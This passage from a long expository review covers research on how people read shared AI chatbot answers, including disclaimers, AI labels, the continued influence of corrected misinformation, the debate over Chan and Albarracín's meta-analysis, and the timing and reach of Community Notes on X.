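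*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scientists and laypeople interpret generic conclusions alike. Participants read 18 one-sentence conclusions from published research and rated each on five-point scales. Laypeople rated the generic conclusions as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings on the same survey.

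The result suggests how readers could come to take a claim more broadly without any change in its wording. A scientist writes a generic, expecting readers to supply the usual limits. A chatbot interprets it more broadly than the scientist meant and repeats it, and a layperson then interprets the chatbot's sentence more broadly than the scientist would. In Peters and Chin-Yee's summaries, models also wrote generics where the original study had been more careful.

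### General warnings

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears with every answer, so readers can't use it to tell which claims deserve less trust. The name "ChatGPT" in a retelling has the same limitation.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* whether a fuller warning works better than a standard disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either the disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards were either general or specific to health, and came with or without an explanation of how the models produce errors. Everyone then watched the same five health conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

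The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But overall, people who saw the cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who knew more about AI became more confident, while those who dislike analytical thinking became less confident.

These results support long warnings less strongly than they appear to. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, rate its importance and write a short reflection, which no chatbot company could ask of its users. The cards also wouldn't fit in a screenshot. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect. It also measured general trust, not whether people could tell good answers from bad ones.

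### Labels that say a machine wrote it

An AI label, unlike a disclaimer, gives only the origin of a text. It is unclear whether the label makes people more sceptical.

*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. AI wrote all the arguments, but some people saw a label crediting an AI model, some saw one crediting a human expert, and some saw no label. The arguments moved people's support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or how willing they were to share it. Most people had noticed the labels, since 92% said they believed them.

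However, the AI label described the author in rather flattering terms, as an expert AI model trained in US policy. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have made a worse impression. The researchers also corrected the errors in the texts by hand and chose issues on which people were open to persuasion. They collected the data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

An experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that labelling posts as AI-generated made accurate ones seem less credible and false ones more credible. According to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*, 433 people rated eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network, on subjects such as food safety and heart health. Some posts were accurate and others imitated common rumours. The label, shown on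 some of the posts, was a notice that AI had generated the content, beginning with the word "Attention".

The researchers suggest that people regard machines as objective, so the label makes a post seem more credible. This explains why false posts gained credibility, but accurate posts should have gained it too. Perhaps people also expect a machine to be poor at explaining science. Or the label may have made readers pay less attention to the content and rely on their general opinion of AI, which would pull true and false posts towards the same middling rating. Listeners in the forecasting experiments did something similar when a retelling gave them little information.

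The results of the two experiments are hard to reconcile. If labels generally made accurate text less credible, the corrected policy arguments should have lost credibility, but they didn't. The posts and arguments differed in almost every way, including country, subject and label wording, so neither result is a reliable guide to how readers would respond to a label on a chatbot screenshot.

A broader synthesis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies threats to information, reached a similar conclusion after combining 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. On average, labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-made misinformation, but the effect varied greatly with the medium, design and context. The summary in the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence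 on Countermeasures* advises against relying on labels alone. Lower credibility is the desired result for misinformation, but it would be a drawback for a correct answer.

There is a more basic reason not to expect much from labels. How far a label should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often it appears on true statements than on false ones:

odds of truth after seeing the label = odds before × (share of true statements with the label ÷ share of false statements with it)

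If a chatbot labels every answer, the label appears on all the true answers and all the false ones, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. If 80 of 100 labelled answers are right, a reader who trusts all of them a little less moves closer to the truth on the 20 wrong answers and further from it on the other 80. In a feed that mixes human and AI posts, a label is informative to the extent that AI is wrong more or less often than people are. Machine-readable marks of origin have the same limit, even when they are hard to remove.

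A label still has other uses. Someone who knows a sentence came from a chatbot can ask the chatbot again, look for its sources or wonder what the prompt was.

### Who expresses the doubt, and who gets the blame

Stavrova and colleagues found that people trusted tweets about research less when the wording was uncertain. News readers don't always react that way, and their reaction seems to depend on whose doubt is reported. In 2022 Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke tested this with four versions of a *Newsweek* article about the discovery of genetic markers for depression. Each version presented the discovery as either certain or uncertain, and attributed that judgement either to the scientists who made the discovery or to outsiders.

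According to the summary in Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, presenting a study's findings as uncertain did little harm overall. Readers found the news most credible when the study's own scientists admitted its limits, and least credible when outside scientists raised them. Admitting a weakness makes a researcher look honest, but the same point sounds like criticism when an outsider makes it. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the difference may be small.

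This can be true even though it seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, in which people lost confidence in a chatbot that admitted doubt. Readers can think better of a source for admitting doubt and still be less sure that a particular answer is right, which is how a hedge should work.

A chatbot's role is not obvious. It admits its own limits when it says "I'm not sure", but when it says that studies of coffee cannot show cause, it comments on other people's research as an outsider, unless it reports that the researchers say so themselves. They usually do, so "The researchers caution that" may be a better opening than "However". It also lets a friend who retells the answer attribute the doubt to the researchers. This suggestion extrapolates from one experiment with a news article.

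Readers can also blame the wrong source for a mistake. In BBC audience research published in October 2025, alongside the European study of AI answers about news, just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to summarise news accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. When people saw errors in a summary, they said they blamed the news providers as well as the AI companies, even where the AI had introduced the mistake. This finding is self-reported but plausible, because a summary that begins "According to the BBC" puts the BBC's name next to the error, and a person who sees only that sentence has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it.

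### Forgetting where a claim came from

A reader may notice a warning, take it seriously and later forget it while remembering the claim. Psychologists call one version of this the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. In the strict sense, belief in the message must rise after the first reading, not just fade more slowly than belief in a message from a trusted source.

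In the 1940s, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that an army film had changed some of American soldiers' opinions more nine weeks after they saw it than five days after. In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, supposedly came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trustworthy sources were more persuasive, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared.

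Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments and asked in 1974 whether it was time to abandon the idea. In 1988 Greenwald, Anthony Pratkanis and others reported 17 more experiments showing that, for the effect to occur, people had to pay attention to the arguments and learn only afterwards that the source was unreliable. They attributed the effect to the warning's influence fading faster than that of the arguments. A 2004 review by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín combined the available studies and supported these conditions. It also found that the effect was stronger when both the arguments and the warning made a strong initial impression.

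None of these experiments involved chatbots. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen comes after the arguments, as the effect requires, but most users probably notice it too little to develop much scepticism that could wear off. The effect seems more likely when a warning is striking. Suppose somebody reads a persuasive passage about coffee keeping the mind sharp, then dismisses it on learning that the chatbot was playing a 1950s advertiser. A month later, she may remember that coffee is good for the brain without knowing why she thinks so.

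A reminder can bring the scepticism back. In 1953, three weeks after a talk, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people who had given it, and trusted speakers again had more influence than distrusted ones. Before the reminder, those people still had the information in memory but weren't using it, much like the retellers who described a forecast's reliability only when asked. A saved screenshot can provide that reminder if it shows the prompt, but someone who heard the claim in conversation has no record to check.

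## Whether corrections undo a first impression

A false claim can keep affecting people's reasoning after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose the friend who said at dinner that coffee prevents dementia rereads the chatbot's answer the next morning, notices that the studies cannot show cause, and texts everyone to take the claim back. They may all believe the correction and still think of coffee as protecting the brain.

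*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes a correction that failed. In 2021 the British government's chief scientific adviser mistakenly told a news conference that 60% of the people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in England were fully vaccinated. He corrected the figure on social media, but the wrong one had already circulated widely, and people cited it as evidence that the vaccines didn't work. Many of them had presumably never seen the correction. The continued influence effect is a separate problem, because it also affects people who have seen the correction.

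### The warehouse fire

Researchers usually study the effect with a story about a warehouse fire, based on materials that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, had 64 students at the University of Michigan read 13 short messages about the investigation, one to a page, without turning back. Some students read in message 5 that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A police investigator later corrected this, reporting that the closet had been empty before the fire. One group read the correction immediately, in message 6, and another in message 12. A control group learned from the start that the closet was empty and never read about paint or gas.

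The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages, two checked whether the students had noticed a correction, and ten required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" A student who answered "the gas cylinders" or "careless storage" was still using the withdrawn report.

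Both groups that had read the correction relied on the withdrawn report more often than the control group, and whether the correction came immediately or six messages later made no significant difference. The students who read it in the very next message had hardly had time to draw conclusions from the report, so they must have gone back to it when a question called for it. This counts against what had been the obvious explanation, that people draw conclusions from a claim before the correction arrives and can't track them all down afterwards. A chatbot that corrects itself in its next reply may therefore not undo the effect of the first, even for a user who reads both.

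Johnson and Seifert also compared two wordings of the correction. A direct statement that there had been no paint or gas seemed to work slightly better than one that put the denial in a subordinate clause, although the difference could be due to chance.

The control group shows what people would think if they had never met the claim. The experiment had no group that read the claim without a correction, so it can't show how much good the correction did. Later researchers often included all three groups, which lets them measure two things:

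what the correction removed = belief without a correction − belief after the correction

what remained = belief after the correction − belief of people who never met the claim

In experiments like this one, a correction typically removes at most half of the references to the false claim.

### Why people keep using a claim they know is false

One explanation is that the correction doesn't come to mind. A question about explosions reminds people of gas cylinders but doesn't remind them that an investigator withdrew the report. People in these experiments generally remember the correction when asked about it directly. Similarly, the people who retold forecasts could describe a speaker's reliability when asked but otherwise left it out.

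Another explanation concerns the mental model, the picture of an event that people build as they read. In the story, gas cylinders explain the explosions and why the fire was so fierce. Without them, the explosions have no cause. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory that people find such gaps uncomfortable and prefer a complete but wrong account to a correct but incomplete one. In the fuller report that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, the false claim had less influence when the correction supplied a different cause. Arson is the usual example. This is good but not decisive evidence for the theory, because "it was arson" may also be easier to remember than "the closet was empty".

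People might also have reason to doubt the correction. If the closet was empty, it is odd that anyone reported gas cylinders in it, so a reader may suspect that the first report was right. In *The Implications of Corrections: Then Why Did You Mention It?*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested corrections that explained the mistaken report, for instance by saying that an expected delivery of paint and gas had not arrived. These did only marginally better than a plain correction.

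Connor Desai and Reimers tested the same idea on 365 Americans, who read about the fire as a series of tweets. Some saw a plain correction, while others also learned that the false report had been a lie or an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced references to the paint and gas, but the explanations had no detectable additional effect. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result. So explaining that a chatbot made something up probably adds little to saying that it is false. None of these explanations gave the actual cause of the fire, which readers would need if the problem is a gap in their mental model.

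Doubt about the person making a correction still matters. In the experiment reported in *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more when its source had expertise and integrity. A doctor in the group chat can probably correct the coffee claim more effectively than the friend who got it wrong.

*To be continued*, a recent series of six experiments with 1,446 participants, tested whether the effect depends on memory failures. Participants often relied on a false claim even though they recognised it as misleading, and those who used it knowingly relied on it more overall. They said they used it because it was relevant and helped explain events. This counts against a pure memory account, since these people hadn't forgotten the correction. It fits the mental-model theory better, except that people seem to choose the complete story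 deliberately.

It also suggests that the standard questions may exaggerate the effect. Someone who has to say what could have caused an explosion, and has read about only one thing that explodes, may guess it without believing it. When the researchers debriefed the participants, the effect shrank most among those who had identified the claim as misleading, which suggests that many of them had repeated the claim more because it was a convenient answer than because they believed it.

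### How much a correction removes

In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues averaged the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that corrections lowered belief in false claims by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a correction believed the claim less strongly than about 90% of people who didn't see one. But the false claims still had large effects after they were corrected.

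Such averages rely heavily on studies that use invented stories, about which participants have no prior opinions. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which corrections of real-world misinformation were up to 60% less effective than corrections of constructed examples.

Chan and Albarracín's second meta-analysis, published in 2023, covered claims about science and was much bleaker. It concluded that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". They first reported an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, which many papers still cite. After finding mistakes in how they had coded some results, they corrected the average to 0.11, based on 245 effects in 75 studies. The margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.26, so the average could be zero.

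The argument is about what this number measures. Suppose people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100. Those who never heard it average 30, those who heard it average 70, and those who heard it and then saw a correction average 50. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points higher than if people had never heard the claim. Chan and Albarracín counted what corrections removed as positive and what remained as negative, then combined the two, which gives zero in this example.

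In simplified form, if a false claim raises belief by *M* and a correction removes a share *p* of that, then

combined score = ½ × [*pM* − (1 − *p*)*M*] = (*p* − ½) × *M*

A score of zero therefore means that corrections removed half of the claim's effect on belief. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, describe a negative score as a sign of backfiring, but it can also mean that corrections removed less than half of that effect.

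In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that the meta-analysis's null result came from pooling two different kinds of effect. They estimated that 35% of the papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín went through the same 52 papers and found six that had done so, or about 12%.

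Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4* on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compared the calculation to a way of judging a diet. If someone hopes to lose ten pounds but loses five, nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

Chan and Albarracín defend the combined score for three reasons. They use "debunking" to mean getting rid of a false belief, not just weakening it. Only 28% of the experiments measured both what the correction removed and what remained, so combining the two let them use far more of the data. Publication bias also seemed to run in opposite directions for the two measures. Researchers who study corrections may leave failures unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where little persisted, so pooling the two makes the data look more balanced.

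These are decent reasons to use the score to compare one kind of correction with another, which was the project's main purpose, but they don't make it a good one-line answer to whether corrections work. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main result from the original data and code, but nobody had disputed the calculation.

The two sides disagree much less once the effects are separate:

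| Analysis of the corrected data | What corrections removed | What remained | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Albarracín | 0.39 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Simmons | 0.48 | 0.39 | 55% |

The middle columns are in standard deviations, and the last column is the amount corrections removed divided by the sum of the middle two. This share is rough because the two averages come partly from different experiments. Simmons also warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them differ so much and some of the results may be invalid. Still, "about half" is a reasonable summary and is close to what the warehouse experiments suggest.

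Corrections of science claims therefore work, but incompletely. Chan and Albarracín's estimate of 0.39 is well below the 2017 figures, though they write that they never suggested corrections had no effect. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also concludes that debunking reduces misperceptions without eliminating them. It cites evidence that fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

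The statement also recommends explaining in detail why a claim is wrong. But in the 2017 meta-analysis, more detailed corrections went together with more persistence of the false claim. This comparison was between studies, though, and researchers may have written more detailed corrections for claims that were harder to dislodge. An experiment that varies only the amount of detail would be better evidence.

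### A misleading article by ChatGPT

Corrections of AI-written text have had far fewer tests. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most of them read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everybody. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. The byline named either ChatGPT or a human author, which made no significant difference to the article's influence. A control group read something harmless. Everyone then did a word puzzle for a minute and rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory.

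In the first experiment, some people saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others first read a 174-word warning about how AI systems pick up biases and make things up. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but neither it nor the disclaimer significantly reduced the article's influence on readers' views. Unlike the experiment with risk cards, this one included a group that saw no warning, so it could test the effect of the standard disclaimer.

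For the second experiment, the researchers wanted an article that somebody could fact-check, so they had ChatGPT invent experts, statistics and a conference. They expanded the warning to 301 words and added a 77-word correction after the article. In the correction, people read that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, along with a few standard criticisms of the theory. This time some people received the warning, some the correction and some both.

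The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence each measure left in place. When groups are about the same size, the difference between two group averages is proportional to the square root of a statistic called *F*, so

influence left = √(*F* for the treated group against the control group) ÷ √(*F* for the article alone against the control group)

For the correction, this gives √12.05 ÷ √37.51, or about 57%.

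| Experiment | What people saw besides the article | Influence left | Significantly less than with the article alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT's disclaimer | 90% | No |
| First | General warning about AI | 89% | No |
| Second | Longer warning about AI | 70% | No |
| Second | Specific correction | 57% | Yes |
| Second | Warning and correction | 24% | Yes |

Spearing and colleagues conclude that only the combination of warning and correction eliminated the article's influence, because that group's views did not differ significantly from the control group's. But the table suggests that about a quarter of the influence may have remained, which was too little for a study of this size to distinguish from none. The warning alone removed 30% of the influence and the correction alone removed 43%, so the combination did roughly what one would expect from adding the two.

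The correction's advantage over the warning is less certain than the last column suggests. The correction's effect was statistically significant and the warning's narrowly missed significance, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that the short disclaimer failed and that combining a warning with a correction helped.

The correction had to address seven arguments in 77 words, so a more detailed one might have worked better. But everyone saw it right after the article and answered the questions minutes later, while someone who reads a misleading screenshot may not see a correction until days later, if at all. The experiments also covered only one economic topic, on which most people had no firm opinion, so they don't show how well a correction would work on a claim that readers badly want to believe.

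A more specific warning can help. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people who learned about the continued influence effect in detail beforehand relied less on claims that the researchers later withdrew. But a chatbot would have difficulty fitting such a detailed warning above every answer.

### Corrections fade

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 participants in total. People updated their beliefs immediately after reading a fact-check, but most of the effect had disappeared two weeks later.

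Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes the design in more detail. The first experiment used true and false claims about American politicians that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had examined. Participants rated them straight away and again after two weeks. The second used the misleading claims that Kamala Harris supported defunding the police and that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare. The researchers randomly varied how long participants waited before rating the claims again, and the effect weakened after about five to seven days.

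Some participants in the second experiment also received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate, without the whole fact-check being repeated. They held on to the correction for up to two weeks. According to *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from the researchers' group, people may still remember the correction but no longer have it at the front of their minds. If so, corrections fade for much the same reason that reliability information drops out of a retelling, and a prompt helps in both cases.

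*Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with a real campaign claim during the 2017 British general election. The correction worked across political divisions, but only in the short term.

All these claims were political, and people hear political claims repeatedly, so these corrections may fade faster than corrections about coffee would. It's also unclear how far the results reflect people returning to a false belief. A correction's effect is the difference between people who saw it and people who didn't, so it would also shrink if those who didn't see it gradually lost interest in the claim.

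Reminders of a correction would be hard to deliver once an AI answer has been shared. A chatbot could return to its mistake the next time the same user asks about the subject, but it can't remind friends who saw a screenshot of the answer. The screenshot stays in their chat and may bring the wrong claim back to mind whenever somebody scrolls past it.

### Conclusions that outlast the claim

People draw conclusions from a claim, and they can keep those conclusions after the claim is corrected. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) had 263 Americans read a news article about a fictional fraud, then showed half of them a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced beliefs about the accused's character. A second study with 429 Dutch adults found the same across several correction formats. Van Huijstee and colleagues point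 out that a correction often doesn't logically address such conclusions. Learning that a man did not commit this fraud, for example, doesn't prove that he is honest.

Political scientists call a similar effect "belief echoes", Thorson's (2016) term for attitudes that persist after a correction has succeeded. In her three experiments in *Belief Echoes*, negative information about politicians still affected people's attitudes after they had accepted that it was false, even when the correction came immediately. In one case, the false allegation was that a candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, this allegation still affected attitudes after the correction only when the candidate belonged to the party that the participant opposed.

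But a correction can sometimes undo a first impression of a person. Chae and colleagues found no lasting belief echoes in their much larger experiments. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments with about 300 people each, in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One statement accused him of having an affair with his best friend's wife, kicking his dog in the head or cutting down his neighbours' chestnut tree, depending on the experiment. The researchers later explicitly retracted the accusation for some participants.

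After the retraction, people who had read about the affair or the tree liked John about as much as people who had never seen the accusation. Only the accusation about the dog still affected how much people liked him. The three experiments combined gave no conclusive evidence for or against continued influence, and Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that the true effect may be very small. Their retraction was unusually clear ("John did NOT have an affair") and came only a few statements after the accusation.

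The difference from the warehouse fire makes sense if corrections fail mainly because they leave gaps in a mental model. People need a cause to understand a story about explosions, but most can think about John without the affair. Each accusation came with a related detail, such as John and his wife seeing a marriage therapist, but couples see therapists for many reasons. By this reasoning, a false AI answer will be harder to correct if it explains something the reader has been wondering about, such as why her father never developed dementia.

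### Readers who see only the correction

Researchers used to worry more about corrections doing harm. *Evaluation of a template for countering misinformation* listed four main situations in which a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. In one, people might reject a very authoritative correction because they resent being told what to think.

Another worry was that a correction has to mention the false claim and so makes it more familiar, which would matter most for people who had never heard it. When someone texts a group chat that coffee has not been shown to prevent dementia, the message also reaches members who missed the dinner. In 2020 Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick published three experiments testing this, using claims that were new to the participants and a delay of a week. Overall, people who had seen only the correction did not hold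 stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. The friend can therefore repeat the claim to deny it, and probably should, because a vague apology for "what I said last night" would leave people unsure what to stop believing.

### Restoring a lost qualification

Many shared AI answers are accurate but misleading when read alone, so they need something other than a correction. In the warehouse story, there was no gas in the closet, so the claim should be dropped completely. The sentence saying coffee drinkers are 25% less likely to develop dementia accurately reports the invented studies. Someone who reads only that sentence may wrongly conclude that coffee causes the lower risk, but replying "that's false" would also be inaccurate.

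When an answer is cropped, the reader supplies the false cause, a situation researchers have rarely tested. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) points out that most studies of continued influence have used misinformation that states a false cause outright. Van Huijstee's results suggest that a conclusion the reader has inferred may be harder to undo than a false statement, particularly if the person restoring the qualification doesn't mention that conclusion. For example, "Nobody has shown that coffee is the reason" addresses the mistake directly, while "Most participants were older adults in Europe and North America" is true and relevant but gives a reader no reason to stop believing that coffee protects the brain.

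The measure of success would also have to change. In the standard experiments, a perfect correction returns people to what they would have believed if they had never met the claim. Someone who receives the missing qualification should end up believing what a reader of the full answer believes, so the comparison becomes

error left = belief after the qualification arrives − belief of people who read the full answer

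This number can fall below zero, because a reader who learns that the studies can't show cause may decide that they are worthless, which is also wrong. Measuring how often that happens would require an experiment with three groups: one that reads the full answer, one that reads only the excerpt, and one that reads the excerpt and later gets the qualification. There was no reason to include the first group in the experiments on false claims.

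A qualification might be easier to accept than a correction, because people don't have to give up a fact or wonder why anyone mentioned it. It might also be easier to ignore, because readers see no contradiction between "25% less likely" and "other explanations are possible". The 1994 warehouse experiment suggests that a qualification is more likely to influence readers if it offers another cause. "People who drink coffee may be healthier to begin with" gives them another explanation for the 25%, whereas "more research is needed" leaves coffee as the only one. This is an extrapolation from an experiment that used a story about a fire, but it would be easy to test.

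Research on corrections offers little guidance on restoring certainty lost in retelling, because it mostly measures whether people believe a claim less. A flatmate who has heard only that ChatGPT said something about bleach and ammonia needs to become more certain.

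## Whether corrections reach the copies

In experiments on corrections, researchers make sure that participants read them. Outside the laboratory, someone who received a wrong AI answer secondhand may never see a correction. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, gets the wrong answer that it is, and sends a screenshot to her family. She sees the correction in the chatbot's next reply, and a week later the company fixes the error for all users, but her family still has only the screenshot.

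Nobody seems to have tracked how often corrections of AI answers reach people who saw a copy. The closest well-measured case is Community Notes, which lets volunteers attach corrections to posts on X. Corrections should reach people more easily there than with a screenshot, because a note sits directly beneath the post, where everyone who opens it afterwards can see it.

### How a note gets onto a post

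On X's Community Notes, a volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Ordinary users can't see the note while other volunteers rate how helpful it is. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that X displays a note only if raters on both sides of politics find it helpful, even if a majority of its ratings are good. X's algorithm estimates where raters stand politically from their past ratings.

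This makes it hard for one political camp to push its own notes through, but it also keeps many good notes hidden. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, looked at the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 American elections with the most votes. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two.

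### A large effect that comes late

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with a weighted mix of posts whose notes were never displayed, matched on growth in reposts, likes, replies and views before the note appeared. Posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison posts over the next 48 hours, but only 11.6% fewer over their whole lives.

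The two figures fit together because most reposts happen early. Without a note, the average post would have had 2,234 reposts, and with one it had 1,975, a difference of 259. If those 259 are 46.1% of the reposts that were still to come, about 562 were still to come, or a quarter of the total. The other 1,672 had already happened. In general,

total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note

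which here gives 0.252 × 46.1%, or 11.6%. The table applies the same formula to notes that arrived at different speeds, with the second column worked out from the other two.

| When the note appeared | Reposts still to come | Reduction after the note | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours after the post | 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
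| More than 47 hours | 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Fast and slow notes may go to different kinds of posts, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

Views are a better measure of how many people a correction misses, since anyone who sees a post can screenshot it. Notes reduced later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%. By the same arithmetic, the average post that eventually got a note received about 1.7 million of its 2.7 million views before the note appeared.

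A larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), found much the same. It followed the reposts of about 237,000 posts from October 2022 to June 2024, and compared how reposting changed for posts that displayed a note and for matched posts that didn't. According to JLU Giessen's *BWL XI*, a university notice about the journal version, notes reduced later spread by 61.2% but total engagement by only 14.9%. Dividing the second figure by the first again suggests that only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different periods.

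The 46% and 61% estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, the larger study's estimates were between 45.6% and 55.2%. The effect then grew to about 70% by the middle of 2024.

The notes already work well enough, but they appear too late. Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while these posts typically got half of the reposts from their first 36 hours in just over six hours. De la Fuente and colleagues found a median delay of 15.6 hours in the year to March 2025. Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

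Delays vary a lot with the subject. For posts about the war between Israel and Hamas, ProPublica found a median delay of just over five hours in early November 2023, after X had improved its system. In ISD's sample of 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only five got a visible note. Their median delay was 46 hours, though a median from so few posts is unreliable.

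### Posts that never get a note

Those averages leave out posts without any note, which are the great majority even among posts people doubt. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 under which somebody had asked Grok whether the post was true. By October, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% displayed one.

Grok typically answered within a minute, while the typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. But Grok's answer appears under the question, where few people see it, and it may be wrong. Wack and Warren cite a test by Thomas Renault and colleagues in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only slightly more often, on 59.3%.

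Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true. If those verdicts are roughly right, people who doubt a post are about as likely to need reassurance as correction. Community Notes can't provide that reassurance because X doesn't display notes that call a post accurate, even when raters find them helpful. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes in the sample. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims either, since only about 8% of the verdicts in a large collection from 39 organisations were "true". If someone posts a chatbot's correct warning about bleach and ammonia and the replies dismiss it as AI nonsense, no note can appear beneath the post to confirm the warning.

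### When the post becomes a picture

A note is normally attached to one post. A screenshot taken before the note appeared doesn't show it, and anyone taking a screenshot later can crop the note out. Notes nearly double the odds that the author deletes the post. Deletion stops the original from spreading, but it presumably removes the note too, so someone who receives a screenshot and looks for the original will find neither the post nor the note.

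X has partly solved this for pictures. Since 2023, volunteers have been able to mark a note as applying to an image, not just the post containing it. The note then appears automatically on recent and future posts with a matching image, according to MediaPost's *Twitter Expands 'Community Notes' To Images*. X later did the same for videos. Meta is more cautious. Its notes can spread to identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, but only if enough contributors agree, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

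A screenshot of a wrong AI answer could carry a Community Note wherever people repost it on X, but only if someone writes a note about the image itself and enough volunteers approve it. It is unclear how reliably X would match the image after someone crops it more tightly or highlights a line in yellow, and the note would not appear on copies shared on WhatsApp.

No study appears to have measured how often notes follow copies. The closest study is *Community Notes Across Platforms* by Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), who asked whether notes written for X could help on Bluesky. They took 340 written claims that had received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026 and searched 12.8 million Bluesky posts for them. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 47.8% of these matches, the note already existed when the Bluesky post appeared, so a shared system could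 have attached it immediately.

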